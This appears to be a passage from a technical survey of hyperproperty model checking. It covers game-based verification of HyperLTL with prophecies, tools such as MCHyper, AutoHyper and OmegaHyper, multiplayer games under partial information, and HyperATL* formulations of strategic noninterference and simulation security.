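For some formulas no finite k is enough. Over the same two-state system, consider

∀π. ∃π′. a_π′ ↔ F a_π

The first step of π′ must contain a exactly when a occurs somewhere on π. The formula holds because the system has runs that start with a and runs that start without it. But the refuter can beat a verifier with lookahead k by avoiding a until the verifier has chosen the first step of π′. If that step contains a, the refuter never plays a. Otherwise, it plays a immediately afterward. Prophecies, which are yes-or-no hints about the rest of π, can give the verifier information that no fixed lookahead provides.

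### Strategies as certificates

Checking whether a strategy wins is easy, even though finding a winning one may be hard. Once the strategy is connected to the second copy, it determines every move there, so only the refuter's choices remain open. A standard model checker can then test whether ψ holds on every run of the combined system. This takes no more computation than LTL model checking on the system and strategy together.

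Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025) point out in *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* that a strategy can therefore serve as a certificate. Someone who doesn't trust the tool that found the strategy can check it with another tool. When automatic methods are too slow, users can also construct a strategy themselves from what they know about the design.

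The exact method, by contrast, provides evidence only when the property fails. It can then return a run that has no witness, and there is always such a run that consists of a finite beginning followed by a loop repeated forever. Checking that no run of the system matches this run is again an ordinary LTL problem.

| Method | Cost in system size | Cost in formula length | Can prove the property | Can refute it |
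|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | polynomial space | exponential space | whenever it holds | whenever it fails |
| Game, tool finds the strategy | polynomial time | doubly exponential time | if a winning strategy exists | no |
| Game, user supplies the strategy | logarithmic space, counting the strategy | polynomial space | if the supplied strategy wins | no |

### What MCHyper could check

MCHyper is a model checker for hardware circuits that originally handled only formulas without quantifier alternation. Coenen and colleagues extended it to accept a strategy as a second circuit. The tool connects the strategy to the system copies for the existential quantifiers and passes the result to an existing hardware model checker.

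They tested it on two families of systems. The first was a car's emission control program in a clean and a doped version. They checked robust cleanness on the clean version and its negation on the doped one. The second was Lamport's bakery protocol, in which processes take numbered tickets to decide which one may use a shared resource. The requirement there was symmetry, roughly that for every run there is a matching run with the processes' roles exchanged. The table gives each circuit's size in latches, which store one bit each.

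| System | Latches | Requirement | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emission control, clean, smaller model | 17 | robust cleanness | 1.8 |
| Emission control, clean, larger model | 23 | robust cleanness | 53.4 |
| Emission control, doped, smaller model | 19 | negation of robust cleanness | 2.8 |
| Emission control, doped, larger model | 25 | negation of robust cleanness | 160.1 |
| Bakery protocol | 47 | symmetry, two formulas | 50.6 and 27.5 |
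| Bakery protocol, five processes | 90 | symmetry, two formulas | 461.3 and 472.3 |

A circuit with 90 latches has up to 2⁹⁰ states, though it may reach only a small part of them. Such a circuit is far larger than the 10-state systems of the first prototype. However, the comparison is too favorable to MCHyper because the times don't include the work of devising the strategies.

Earlier studies of the same systems avoided the existential quantifier by replacing each formula with a stronger one that had only universal quantifiers, but someone then had to argue by hand that the replacement implied the original. The extended tool needed no such argument and took about as long as the earlier checks.

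Coenen and colleagues also built a separate tool that searches for strategies by trying larger and larger ones. It took 1.2 seconds to find a one-state strategy for deniability in the dining cryptographers protocol, which lets a group learn whether one of its members paid for dinner without learning who.

### AutoHyper and the return of the exact method

Four years later, *AutoHyper* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2023) presented the first tool that can decide every HyperLTL formula on every finite system, given enough time and memory. The tool eliminates quantifiers as described above but usually avoids the last and largest complementation. After step 2, the property holds exactly when B accepts every run of S, which is a language inclusion problem. Researchers had spent years optimising tools for such problems, and these tools can often settle the question after building only part of the complement,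 although the worst case is as bad as before.

AutoHyper proved GNI for a program with 291 states in 1.46 seconds. Results varied with the inclusion checker. Spot was usually the fastest, but for a program with 225 states it found no answer within a minute, while another checker took 45 seconds.

Beutner and Finkbeiner also used AutoHyper to measure how often the game fails to prove a true property. On randomly generated systems and formulas, the property held in 61.1 per cent of cases, and the game, without prophecies, proved it in 60.4 per cent, so it missed about one true property in ninety. Random formulas may be a poor guide to the ones people want to check, though. Beutner and Finkbeiner note that many published benchmarks have no winning strategy, and that some of their GNI examples need a lookahead supplied by the user.

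In theory, the game should scale better with the size of the system, but in their measurements it was slower than AutoHyper and fell further behind as systems grew. This was partly because their game solver always built the entire reachable game graph, whereas Spot is heavily optimised. The result is therefore evidence against this implementation more than against games in general.

Extra alternations also added less time than in the theoretical worst case, where each complementation brings an exponential increase. On random formulas with up to four alternations, each complementation took about as long as the one before, or less.

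The main alternative to both methods is bounded model checking, which follows the system for a fixed number of steps and gives the resulting problem to a logic solver. It is good at finding short counterexamples, but it can't prove that a system that runs forever meets a requirement such as GNI, which has to hold at every step. HyperQube, a bounded model checker, took 17 seconds to refute a symmetry formula for a five-process bakery protocol, while AutoHyper took 282 seconds. AutoHyper was faster on SNARK, a concurrent data structure with a known bug, taking 96 seconds to HyperQube's 618 on a model with 4,941 states.

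The latest comparison, in *OmegaHyper* (Pacheco, 2026), covers 120 published benchmarks, nearly all with at most one alternation. OmegaHyper keeps AutoHyper's algorithm but shrinks its inputs. It doesn't list every value of variables that never change or that the system chooses afresh at each step. It also splits formulas into parts and merges equivalent states after each product. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per benchmark on a laptop, it decided all but seven. The benchmarks it decided include 22 that neither AutoHyper nor a modified version of it could decide, and 37 that none of the three bounded tools in the comparison could decide.

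The two approaches succeed on different versions of the conference-reviewing model. In the version included in one benchmark suite, the editor always follows the most favourable recommendation. The product of the models has about 10¹⁰ reachable states in the largest instance of this version. OmegaHyper proved GNI in 254 seconds, and none of the other five tools reached a verdict. When the editor may also draw on recommendations for other papers, the corresponding product has about 10¹² states. Two bounded tools found a counterexample to GNI for this version within two seconds, while OmegaHyper did not finish.

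OmegaHyper still has to list every combination of values of the variables that change as the system runs. It ran out of time or memory before the check began on the largest conference models, whose products have 10²⁶ states or more. GNI holds in two of these models, but no tool in the comparison could prove it.

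## Prophecies, partial information and longer quantifier prefixes

The verifier can lose the game even when the formula is true, because it has to choose each step of the witness run before it has seen the rest of π. A prophecy gives it partial information about the rest of π. Beutner and Finkbeiner define a prophecy as an ω-regular set of possible futures of the universally quantified runs, where ω-regular means that a finite automaton can recognise the set. At every step, the verifier learns for each prophecy whether the refuter's runs from that step on belong to the set.

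Abadi and Lamport introduced prophecy variables to prove that one state machine implements another. Their variables record the future as a sequence of states. Coenen and colleagues used the one-bit form in the HyperLTL game, but users had to think of suitable prophecies themselves.

### Hints that bind the refuter

Only the refuter decides how its runs continue, so the refuter has to supply the bits. In the one-step-ahead game, the verifier needs the hint X a_π, "a holds next". To provide it, we add a new proposition p to the system, let p be true or false at every step, and change the formula to

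∀π. ∃π′. G (p_π ↔ X a_π) → G (a_π′ ↔ X a_π)

The refuter now sets p with each of its moves, and the verifier wins every play by making a true on π′ exactly when p is true. If p is always right, π′ stays one step ahead of π, as required. If p is ever wrong, the premise of the implication is false, so the verifier still wins.

The change does not affect whether the formula is true. The extended system contains each original run with every possible sequence of values for p. Wrong values make the implication trivially true, and for the one correct sequence the original requirement must still hold. A win in the extended game therefore still proves the original formula.

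The same method works for a_π′ ↔ F a_π, which no fixed lookahead could handle. Winter and Zimmermann (2025), in *Prophecies all the Way*, describe the hint as a binding commitment. In its first move, the refuter declares whether a will ever occur on π, and it loses if the declaration turns out to be false. One bit at the start is enough here, whereas the one-step-ahead game needs a new bit at every step.

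Prophecies also help with GNI. The verifier loses the plain game on the small program that decides, before reading the secret, whether its output will equal the secret. The verifier wins if it knows the next secret and the next output that the witness run has to match, because it can then choose the branch that allows this combination. Knowing only whether the two will be equal is enough.

Simpler kinds of hint are not always enough. Some formulas need a hint such as "b holds at some even step of π", which LTL can't express but a small automaton can recognise. Others need hints about several runs at once. Over the two-state system that produces every sequence of a, consider

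∀π. ∀π′. ∃π″. a_π″ ↔ G (a_π ↔ a_π′)

The first step of π″ must show whether π and π′ are equal. Suppose every hint concerns only one of the two runs. Finitely many hints sort the infinitely many runs into finitely many classes, so two different runs ρ and ρ′ with the same first state must get the same hints. The verifier then can't distinguish (ρ, ρ) from (ρ, ρ′) when it makes its first move, so that move is wrong for one of them. A single hint about both runs, G (a_π ↔ a_π′), solves the problem.

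### Enough prophecies for every ∀\*∃\* formula

Beutner and Finkbeiner proved in 2022 that for every finite system and every ∀\*∃\* formula (any number of universal quantifiers followed by any number of existential ones), there is a finite set of prophecies with which the verifier wins exactly when the system satisfies the formula. An algorithm can construct this set without first determining whether the formula holds.

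The construction is simplest for ∀π. ∃π′. ψ when the body ψ is a safety property. GNI has such a body. Take a deterministic automaton A that tracks ψ and has a bad state which it enters on any violation and never leaves. For each state q of A and each state s of the system, define the prophecy

P(q, s) = all runs t for which some run t′ of the system, starting in s, makes A accept the pair (t, t′) when A starts in q

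In other words, P(q, s) contains the futures of π that still have a witness starting in s. The verifier's strategy is to keep track of q and always move to a state s for which the refuter has declared that P(q, s) holds. If the formula is true and the refuter's hints are correct, this strategy wins:

1. At the start, π has a witness somewhere in the system because the formula is true. That witness begins in some initial state s, so P(q, s) holds for this s and the initial q.
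2. Suppose the verifier has moved to an s for which P(q, s) holds. Then the rest of π has a witness starting in s. The second state of this witness is a successor of s, and the prophecy for that successor holds in the next round. The verifier therefore always has a declared move available.
3. If A were ever in its bad state, no pair of runs could be accepted from there, so no prophecy for that state could hold. Since a prophecy holds in every round, A never reaches the bad state and the pair satisfies ψ.

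For the one-step-ahead formula, when q is initial and s is the state where a is true, P(q, s) is the set of runs on which a holds next. The construction therefore derives the hint X a_π without needing it as input.

Beutner and Finkbeiner note that these prophecies in effect make the refuter choose the verifier's moves, since each bit declares whether a particular move is safe. The theorem doesn't remove the difficulty, because automata must still check that the refuter's declarations are correct, and these automata can be large.

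### Bodies that are not safety properties

Safe moves are not always enough to win. Take

∀π. ∃π′. G F (a_π′ ↔ X a_π)

Here π′ must predict the next step of π correctly infinitely often, but may be wrong in between. After any finite number of wrong predictions, infinitely many correct ones are still possible, so every move is safe and every prophecy from the safety construction always holds. These prophecies therefore give the verifier no information, and the refuter can make every prediction wrong.

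If a deterministic Büchi automaton tracks the body, the verifier must also make progress, which means repeatedly returning the automaton to accepting states. Prophecies of the form "from s, a witness can reach an accepting state within n steps" would help, but n has no upper limit, so infinitely many would be needed. Beutner and Finkbeiner instead compare the available moves. If the verifier is in state x, the prophecy for a successor s holds when some witness starting in s reaches an accepting state at least as soon as every witness starting in any successor of x. A finite automaton can follow two candidate witnesses in parallel and detect which reaches an accepting state first, without counting steps.

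If the verifier follows these hints, the shortest possible distance to an accepting state falls with every move until the automaton reaches one. This then repeats, so the automaton visits accepting states infinitely often. In the example, the best move is always the one that predicts the next step correctly, so the verifier predicts every step.

Deterministic Büchi automata can't express every LTL formula, so the full proof uses Rabin automata. A Rabin automaton has a list of pairs of state sets, and it accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits the first set only finitely often and the second infinitely often. The verifier commits to one pair at the start. The hints for that pair guide it to make the last visit to the first set as early as possible and then keep returning to the second.

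### How many prophecies, and at what cost

For a safety body, one prophecy for each pair of automaton and system states is enough. With 1,000 system states and 3 automaton states, that is up to 3,000 prophecies. Each prophecy adds a proposition that the refuter can set freely, which doubles the number of states in the extended system.

For general bodies, the number of prophecies can grow with the square of the number of system states, because each prophecy concerns a move from one state to another. Beutner and Finkbeiner reduce this to the order of n log n, where n is the number of states, by encoding the recommended move in binary. They also prove that no fixed number of prophecies is always enough, because for one formula there are systems with about n states that need at least on the order of log n.

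They tested the method in a prototype called HyPro, which first tries the game without prophecies, then with every set of one prophecy, then two, and so on. Because HyPro uses the safety construction, it is guaranteed to reach an answer only for safety bodies, although it also worked on some others. The table shows six of the nine true formulas in their tests that need prophecies, with the time for the whole check.

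| Example | System states | Prophecies constructed | Fewest needed | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Equality of two runs | 2 | 10 | 1 | 0.3 |
| b at an even step | 4 | 20 | 1 | 0.8 |
| GNI, program that chooses before reading the secret | 7 | 14 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Largest prediction example | 20 | 42 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Example designed to need several prophecies | 4 | 16 | 3 | 14.5 |

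One prophecy was enough for seven of the nine formulas, and three were enough for the other two. HyPro also showed that two further formulas were false, each in under a second. The plain game can't show that a formula is false, but with a complete set of prophecies, the verifier loses only if the formula is false.

These systems are tiny. HyPro handled larger ones on formulas that need no prophecies, proving GNI for a program with 129 states in 25 seconds and a symmetry requirement for one with 512 states in 10 seconds. When it merged states with equivalent behaviour before checking, it could handle systems with up to 55,000 states in a few seconds.

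In the worst case, the complete method takes doubly exponential time in the size of the system, which is worse than the exact method's polynomial space. Beutner and Finkbeiner expected tools based on complementation to outperform their own tool, HyPro. They suggest that a better tool would add prophecies only when needed, by analysing how the refuter beats the verifier and learning a hint that prevents it.

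Prophecies are more useful when a person is involved in the proof. Together with the winning strategy, they show which future events the witness depends on, and a user who understands the design may be able to guess the right prophecy. They can also help with infinite-state systems, where complementation is impossible but game-based methods can still work.

### When the verifier sees too much

Prophecies supply information that the verifier lacks. If an existential quantifier comes before a universal one, the step-by-step game instead gives the verifier too much information, letting it react to choices that its run is not supposed to depend on.

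Negating a ∀∃ formula gives an ∃∀ formula, which asserts that some run has no witness. Statements about knowledge also take this form. An agent knows on a run π₁ that ψ holds if ψ holds on every run that the agent cannot distinguish from π₁. So the claim that an adversary learns a secret on some run begins with ∃π₁. ∀π₂.

Beutner and Finkbeiner give a small example of the fault in their 2025 paper on partial information:

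∃π₁. ∀π₂. (X X X a_π₁) ↔ (X X a_π₂)

The formula requires a single run π₁ whose value of a at step 3 equals the value of a at step 2 on every run π₂. A system that produces every sequence of values of a has no such run, because whatever value a has at step 3 of π₁, some run π₂ has the opposite value at step 2.

Now suppose the verifier builds π₁ and the refuter builds π₂, one step at a time, with both players seeing everything. At step 2, the refuter decides whether a is true on π₂. At step 3, the verifier copies that decision to π₁ and wins. Its choice of π₁ depends on π₂, which ∀π₂. ∃π₁ allows but ∃π₁. ∀π₂ does not. The game is unsound for this formula because the verifier wins even though the formula is false. This is a more serious fault than incompleteness, which only leaves some true formulas unproved.

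### One player for each run

The remedy of Beutner and Finkbeiner is to give every run variable its own player and to limit what each player sees. For a formula with variables π₁ to πₙ:

- Player i moves through its own copy of the system and so builds πᵢ. The players take turns, from player 1 to player n, and then start again.
- Player i sees the current and past states of π₁ to πᵢ, but nothing of the later runs. It doesn't see the state of the automaton that tracks the body either, since that could reveal something about them.
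- The players of the existentially quantified runs form a coalition. They win if they have strategies that make the body true whatever the other players do.

In the example, player 1 sees only its own run. Its strategy therefore produces the same π₁ in every play, and some π₂ defeats it, so the coalition loses, which is the correct result. For ∀π₁. ∃π₂, player 2 sees everything, and the game is the original one between refuter and verifier.

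Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025), in *Multiplayer Games With Incomplete Information for Hyperproperty Verification*, illustrate the rule with nested knowledge. It takes four quantifiers, ∃π₁. ∀π₂. ∃π₃. ∃π₄, to say that on some run agent i knows that agent j does not know whether ψ holds. π₂ ranges over the runs that agent i can't tell from π₁. For each of these, π₃ and π₄ are two runs that agent j can't tell from π₂, with ψ true on one and false on the other. In the game used for checking, player 1 sees none of the other players, and player 4 sees all of them. These limits are separate from what agents i and j can observe, which the formula describes.

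If a coalition has winning strategies, the formula holds, because the strategies can be turned into a rule for choosing runs. Given complete runs for all the variables before πᵢ, we feed them to player i's strategy one step at a time and record its moves. These moves form a run for πᵢ that depends only on the runs for earlier variables, as HyperLTL requires. This procedure would fail if player i could also see the runs for later variables, because those runs have not been chosen yet.

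### Why an algorithm can still solve the game

In general, no algorithm can decide whether a coalition of partially informed players can win a game, because two partners may each see something the other doesn't. Each then has to allow for what the other may have seen, for what the other thinks they may have seen themselves, and so on indefinitely.

This can't happen in the verification game. Player 4 sees everything that player 2 sees, so it can use their agreed strategy to work out what player 2 will do. The players can always be ordered so that each sees at least as much as the one before. Beutner and Finkbeiner use the established term "hierarchical information" for this, and known algorithms decide such games.

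The algorithms need a lot of computation because they typically have to track sets of positions that a player can't tell apart. Beutner and Finkbeiner therefore see the main use of the game in proofs that people construct by hand and in certificates that another tool can check. An automatic search needs less computation if it considers only strategies that depend on the current position alone. Winning with such a strategy still proves the formula, but failing to find one doesn't show that the formula is false.

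### A complete method by way of the negation

For ∃\*∀\* formulas, the game needs no prophecies. If the formula is true, there are fixed runs for the existential variables that work against every choice of runs for the universal ones. The coalition wins if each player follows its fixed run, without observing anything else. Planning researchers study this situation under the name conformant planning, where an agent must commit to a sequence of actions that will succeed whatever happens.

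This also gives a complete method for ∀\*∃\* formulas. Negate the formula, which turns it into an ∃\*∀\* formula, and solve the game for the negation. If the coalition wins, the original formula is false, and if it loses, the original is true. The negation of the one-step-ahead formula is

∃π. ∀π′. F ¬(a_π′ ↔ X a_π)

Now the player who builds π belongs to the coalition and can't see π′. In the original game, this player was the refuter and won by waiting for the verifier's prediction and then doing the opposite. Without seeing the prediction, the player has to choose one run π in advance, and some possible run π′ is always exactly one step ahead of π. The coalition loses, so the original formula is true.

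The drawback is that the game now involves partial information. For a ∀\*∃\* formula, the original game can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the system, but a solver for the negated game may have to consider exponentially many sets of positions. Complementation causes much the same growth.

### Longer prefixes

With more alternations, both faults can occur in the same game. In a formula that begins ∀π₁. ∃π₂. ∀π₃. ∃π₄, player 2 may need a hint about the future of π₁, and player 4 may need one about the joint future of π₁, π₂ and π₃. But if player 2 saw the hint meant for player 4, it would learn something about π₃, and the game could become unsound again.

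Beutner and Finkbeiner avoid this by attaching each hint to the universally quantified run just before the player who needs it. The hints for player 4 are propositions on π₃, which player 4 sees but player 2 doesn't. They prove that adding such hints never makes a false formula provable. In this October 2025 paper, they conjecture but do not prove that enough hints always exist for longer prefixes.

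Winter and Zimmermann had already proved such a result in April of that year. They use essentially the same game, in which a coalition with one player for each existential run faces an opponent who controls all the universal runs. For every order of quantifiers, they construct a finite set of prophecies with which the coalition wins exactly when the formula is true. Their result also covers HyperQPTL, an extension of HyperLTL that can quantify over the truth values of a proposition and so express conditions such as "b holds at some even step".

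Winter and Zimmermann allow hints only about universally quantified runs, because the refuter can't guarantee what the coalition will do. Beutner and Finkbeiner also allow hints about earlier witness runs. This is harmless in their game because the players who build those runs can't see the hint and so can't deliberately make it false.

Unlike the theorem for ∀\*∃\* formulas, the more general theorem requires complementing automata, which is the operation that the game was supposed to replace. Winter and Zimmermann need complementation to ensure that a prophecy reveals nothing about later runs. The number of prophecies is bounded only by a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the number of alternations, and solving the game is TOWER-complete in the number of players. HyperLTL model checking is also TOWER-complete, so the game-based approach is no worse in kind, but these results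 give no reason to expect a faster tool. Whether a complete set of prophecies can be built without complementation remains open.

Winter and Zimmermann had earlier studied when a computer could produce the witness runs step by step while reading the universally quantified ones, and found that a bounded lookahead is enough whenever this is possible. No bounded lookahead is enough for a_π′ ↔ F a_π, so a computer can't produce its witness runs this way. Prophecies cover such cases too, because each bit can summarise an infinite future. The verifier's strategy is then a finite-state machine, but it relies on bits that nobody could compute while the run is still unfolding.

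## HyperATL*: matching runs that agents must be able to bring about

In HyperLTL, a witness run may depend on the entirety of the other runs, including their future. This works for requirements about what could have happened, but some requirements concern what a component can achieve while the system is running, without information about the future. *A Temporal Logic for Strategic Hyperproperties* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2021) introduced HyperATL\* for such requirements, replacing "a run exists" with "these agents can bring it about".

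### A scheduler that has to choose first

Beutner and Finkbeiner give the example of a scheduler that passes a secret number to one of two subprograms. One leaks information when it gets an odd number, and the other when it gets an even one. The scheduler has to pick a subprogram before the number arrives, so it can't reliably prevent a leak. Yet they note that the system satisfies GNI, because the witness run is chosen with all the inputs known, so it can be one where each number goes to the subprogram that won't leak.

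Whether GNI holds depends on what a leak looks like. If the wrong subprogram printed the secret number, GNI would fail, because no run could print 3 when the secret is 5. GNI can hold if a leak is a fixed signal that either subprogram may give. The smallest such system has four runs. It first picks mode A or B, then reads a secret flag, and finally shows x (no signal) or y (the signal).

| Mode | Flag | Output |
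|---|---|---|
| A | on | x |
| A | off | y |
| B | on | y |
| B | off | x |

Every flag occurs with every output, so GNI holds as long as the mode stays hidden. But whoever picks the mode before the flag is known can't guarantee output x, because mode A fails if the flag is off and mode B fails if it is on. They can't guarantee output y either. These runs are the same as those of the xor program apart from the names, with the mode as the hidden bit b. But here the hidden choice comes first, as in the small program on which the verifier lost the plain game for GNI.

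HyperLTL can't express the difference because each of its quantifiers treats every choice in the system the same way. Under ∃, all the choices can be made so as to produce the witness, while under ∀, the property must hold whatever the choices are. Here the mode and the flag should be treated in opposite ways.

### Game structures, strategies and outcomes

To separate the two, the model has to record who makes which choice. A game structure consists of:

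- a finite set S of states, with an initial state s₀ and labels that say which propositions are true in each state
- a finite set of agents and a finite set of moves
- a transition function that gives exactly one next state for each state and each combination of moves, one move per agent.

An ordinary finite system is a game structure with a single agent, whose moves pick the next state. For secrecy requirements, Beutner and Finkbeiner (2023) use three agents in *HyperATL*, called H, L and N. When they translate a program into a game structure, H chooses the value wherever the program reads a secret input, L chooses it wherever the program reads a public input, and N makes all the remaining free choices, such as which of two branches to take when the program allows either.

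A strategy for an agent is a function from finite sequences of states to moves, so the agent's choice can depend on everything that has happened so far but not on what happens later. Normally all agents move at the same time, but Beutner and Finkbeiner also allow a step to have several stages, with agents in later stages seeing the moves made in earlier ones.

A coalition A is any set of agents, and F_A assigns a strategy to each member of A. The outcomes of F_A from a state s are all the runs from s in which the members of A follow their strategies and the other agents make any moves. In the four-run system, if N's strategy is to pick mode A, the outcomes are the two runs with mode A.

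In this definition, the agents outside the coalition have no strategy. Every sequence of moves open to them produces an outcome, even a sequence they could find only by luck. A coalition that succeeds on all outcomes would therefore succeed even against opponents who knew its strategies in advance.

### The quantifier ⟨⟨A⟩⟩π

HyperATL\* has the following grammar, in which π is a run variable and A a coalition.

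φ ::= ⟨⟨A⟩⟩π. φ | a_π | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

All parts except the quantifier mean the same as in HyperLTL. For the quantifier, let Π be an assignment of runs to the variables introduced so far:

- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩π. φ holds under Π if there are strategies F_A for the agents in A such that, for every outcome p of F_A, φ holds when Π also assigns p to π.

The outcomes start in s₀ if the quantifier is at the front of the formula. A quantifier can also appear inside a temporal operator, and its outcomes then start in the current state of the most recently introduced run.

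HyperLTL's quantifiers are the two extreme cases of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩π. If A is empty, there are no strategies to choose and every run of the system is an outcome, so ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩π means ∀π. If A contains all the agents, their strategies determine every move and leave exactly one outcome. Any run can be that outcome, because the agents can play its moves in order, so the quantifier means ∃π. Every HyperLTL formula is therefore also a HyperATL\* formula. The double brackets come from ATL\*, an older logic of what coalitions can achieve. HyperATL\* also contains ATL\*, which, like CTL\*, can't compare runs.

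In a formula ∀π. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩π′. φ, the run π is complete before the agents in A choose their strategies. They can use all of π, including its future, but they don't know how the other agents will move on π′.

Each quantifier introduces new strategies, so a formula can't compare two outcomes of the same strategy. For instance, HyperATL* can't express that N has a single strategy under which the output never depends on the secret. Beutner and Finkbeiner excluded such formulas on purpose, because checking them would include the undecidable problem of synthesis from hyperproperties.

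### Strategic noninterference

With =_L again meaning that two runs agree on all public inputs and outputs, strategic noninterference is

∀π. ⟨⟨{N, L}⟩⟩π′. π′ =_L π

For every run π, N and L must be able to reproduce its visible behaviour on π′, whatever secret inputs H supplies. L only has to copy the public inputs of π, so N has the harder task. Unlike GNI, the formula needs no third run to provide the secret inputs, because H is outside the coalition and N and L must succeed against all of its input sequences.

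The four-run system fails this test. Let π be a run with output x. N knows that the output on π′ has to be x, but it must pick the mode before H sets the flag. Each mode produces output y for one of the two flag values.

Strategic noninterference implies GNI in every system that accepts all inputs at every step:

1. Take any two runs π and π′.
2. By strategic noninterference, N and L have strategies that reproduce the visible behaviour of π′ on every outcome.
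3. Let H supply the secret inputs of π one after another. The system accepts them, so this produces an outcome.
4. That outcome has the secret inputs of π and the visible behaviour of π′, so it is the witness that GNI requires.

The converse fails, as the four-run system shows. A specification can also put conditions on the strategies. If N is a scheduler, for example, the formula can require N to give every component a turn infinitely often.

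A system can violate strategic noninterference without leaking. If N picks the mode by flipping a fair coin that nobody else can see, x and y are equally likely whatever the flag is, so an onlooker learns nothing about the flag. The system still violates the formula, which requires N to guarantee one particular output against every flag, including a flag set by someone who knows the mode. This requirement is too strict if the source of the secret can't see the system's internal state, but reasonable if it can.

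### One game after another, or all at once

The quantifiers so far take effect one after another, so each run is complete before the next game starts. HyperATL\* has a second form, in which square brackets around several quantifiers make their games run in parallel:

[⟨⟨A₁⟩⟩π₁. … ⟨⟨Aₖ⟩⟩πₖ] φ

In this semantics, k copies of the system advance together. A strategy maps finite sequences of k-tuples of states to moves, so each agent's move can depend on the states that all the copies have visited so far, but not on their future states. The formula holds if the coalitions have strategies for which every resulting tuple of runs satisfies φ.

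In [∀π. ∃π′] ψ, the first copy moves freely and the agents of the second copy respond to it. These are the roles of the refuter and the verifier in the game of Coenen and colleagues. The formula is true exactly when the verifier can win, so HyperATL\* can state both a ∀∃ requirement and the game used to check it. That the game is a sound method then becomes an implication between two formulas, which Beutner and Finkbeiner prove for any coalition A:

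if [∀π. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩π′] φ holds, then ∀π. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩π′. φ holds.

The proof is the same as for the verifier's strategies. The agents feed the fixed run π to their parallel strategies one state at a time, ignoring its later states at each step. The one-step-ahead game is a counterexample to the converse.

The copies inside the brackets move simultaneously, whereas in the turn-based game the verifier sees the refuter's latest move before it answers. The formula ∀π. ∃π′. G (a_π ↔ a_π′) is always true, since π can be its own witness. But if a can change freely, the bracketed formula is false, because the agents in the second copy would have to guess each new value of a. Beutner and Finkbeiner correct for this by adding n dummy states at the start of the second copy and comparing each step of π with the step of π′ that comes n later. With n = 1, the agents in the second copy see each move before they have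 to match it. Larger values of n also let them see later moves.

If the bracketed form of GNI holds for some delay n, the ordinary form holds too. For the four-run system, n = 2 is enough, because the first two copies have fixed their modes and flags by the time the third has to pick its mode, so the required flag and output are known.

The parallel form can also compare runs that proceed at different speeds. One example is a program that repeatedly reads a secret bit and then flips its output, which takes an extra step for one value of the bit. Beutner and Finkbeiner add an agent, sched, that decides at each step whether the system moves on or stays where it is. The formula [⟨⟨sched⟩⟩π. ⟨⟨sched⟩⟩π′] fair_π ∧ fair_π′ ∧ G (o_π ↔ o_π′) requires that sched can align the outputs of any two runs by delaying them, where "fair" rules out delaying a run forever. The program satisfies this formula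 but violates the version that compares runs in lockstep. Formulas with a premise about inputs need an extra safeguard, since sched could otherwise satisfy them by misaligning the inputs and making the premise false. In asynchronous HyperLTL, which has no general model-checking algorithm, the delays may depend on the complete runs. A HyperATL\* formula of this kind implies its counterpart there, and for two runs the formulas are equivalent if they are "admissible", which mostly means that they require the runs to show the same sequence of values at possibly different speeds. *Verifying Asynchronous Hyperproperties in Reactive Systems* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025) identifies a larger decidable class, using a game in which delays are moves. Formulas in this class can also compare expressions, such as whether any of several bits is set.

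### Matching one step at a time

In strategic noninterference, N knows the whole of π in advance. Simulation-based security, an older family of definitions, requires N to match π as it unfolds. A security simulation is a relation R between states with two properties. Whenever (s, t) ∈ R:

- s and t show the same outputs.
- If s can move to s′ on some public and some secret input, then for every secret input, t can move on that secret input and the same public input to some t′ with (s′, t′) ∈ R.

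A system is simulation secure if some security simulation relates its initial state to itself. In HyperATL\*, with the second copy delayed by one step, this is

[∀π. ⟨⟨N⟩⟩π′] G (l_π ↔ X l_π′) → G (o_π ↔ X o_π′)

The delay is necessary because the definition lets the choice of t′ depend on s′. In the proof in Beutner and Finkbeiner's 2021 paper, N also moves after it knows the inputs its own copy receives in that step. Given a security simulation R, N wins by always moving to a state that R relates to the current state of the first copy. Conversely, if N has a winning strategy, the pairs of states that can arise while the public inputs agree form a security simulation.

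Cassez, van der Meyden and Zhang (2014), in *The Complexity of Synchronous Notions of Information Flow Security*, give an example that shows what the step-by-step condition adds. A system reads a secret bit, shows one more 0, and from then on shows either only 0s or only 1s. It chooses between these continuations immediately if the secret is 1, and one step later if the secret is 0. Both continuations are possible for both secrets, so an observer learns nothing about the secret. But the system is not simulation secure, because the state reached after secret 0 still allows both continuations, while each state reached after secret 1 allows only one and so can't match it. Strategic noninterference holds if N moves after H, because N knows from π which continuation to pick.

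### When the secret user is the one who leaks

Simulation security can thus reject systems that leak nothing. GNI, by contrast, can accept systems that leak when the source of the secrets wants to pass them on. Wittbold and Johnson showed this with a repeated version of the xor program, which outputs h xor b with a new random b at each step. As long as b is hidden, the program works as a one-time pad, an unbreakable form of encryption. But if the user who enters h can see b first, they can send the bit c to an onlooker by entering h = c xor b. The output is then c xor b xor b, which is c. The user can send a message of any length this way, in plain text.

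GNI holds throughout, since every sequence of outputs is compatible with every sequence of secret inputs. The problem is that the user chooses each input after seeing b, rather than following a fixed sequence.

Wittbold and Johnson's nondeducibility on strategies therefore considers every strategy of the secret user. In the formulation of Cassez and colleagues, a strategy chooses H's next input from what H has observed and done so far, and every visible behaviour of the system must be possible under every such strategy. The channel violates this requirement because a user who always enters h = 1 xor b rules out the output 0. Cassez and colleagues consider the weaker requirement, about input sequences, appropriate if H can be trusted not to signal deliberately. The stronger requirement also covers Trojan horses, which are malicious programs planted on the secret side. In systems whose users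 share no clock, the corresponding definitions of the two requirements are equivalent.

Beutner and Finkbeiner express nondeducibility on strategies by a formula equivalent to

∀π. ¬⟨⟨H⟩⟩π′. ¬(π′ =_L π)

For every run π, H must be unable to avoid π's visible behaviour on π′. This implies GNI. If GNI failed, some fixed input sequence for H would be incompatible with some visible behaviour, and H could avoid that behaviour by entering the sequence regardless of what it sees.

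The formula is stricter than Wittbold and Johnson's definition because HyperATL\* lets every strategy depend on the complete state. If the system hides b from the secret user, it satisfies their definition but still violates the formula. *Strategy Logic, Imperfect Information, and Hyperproperties* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025) acknowledges that agents who see the complete state are unrealistic in most models of real situations.

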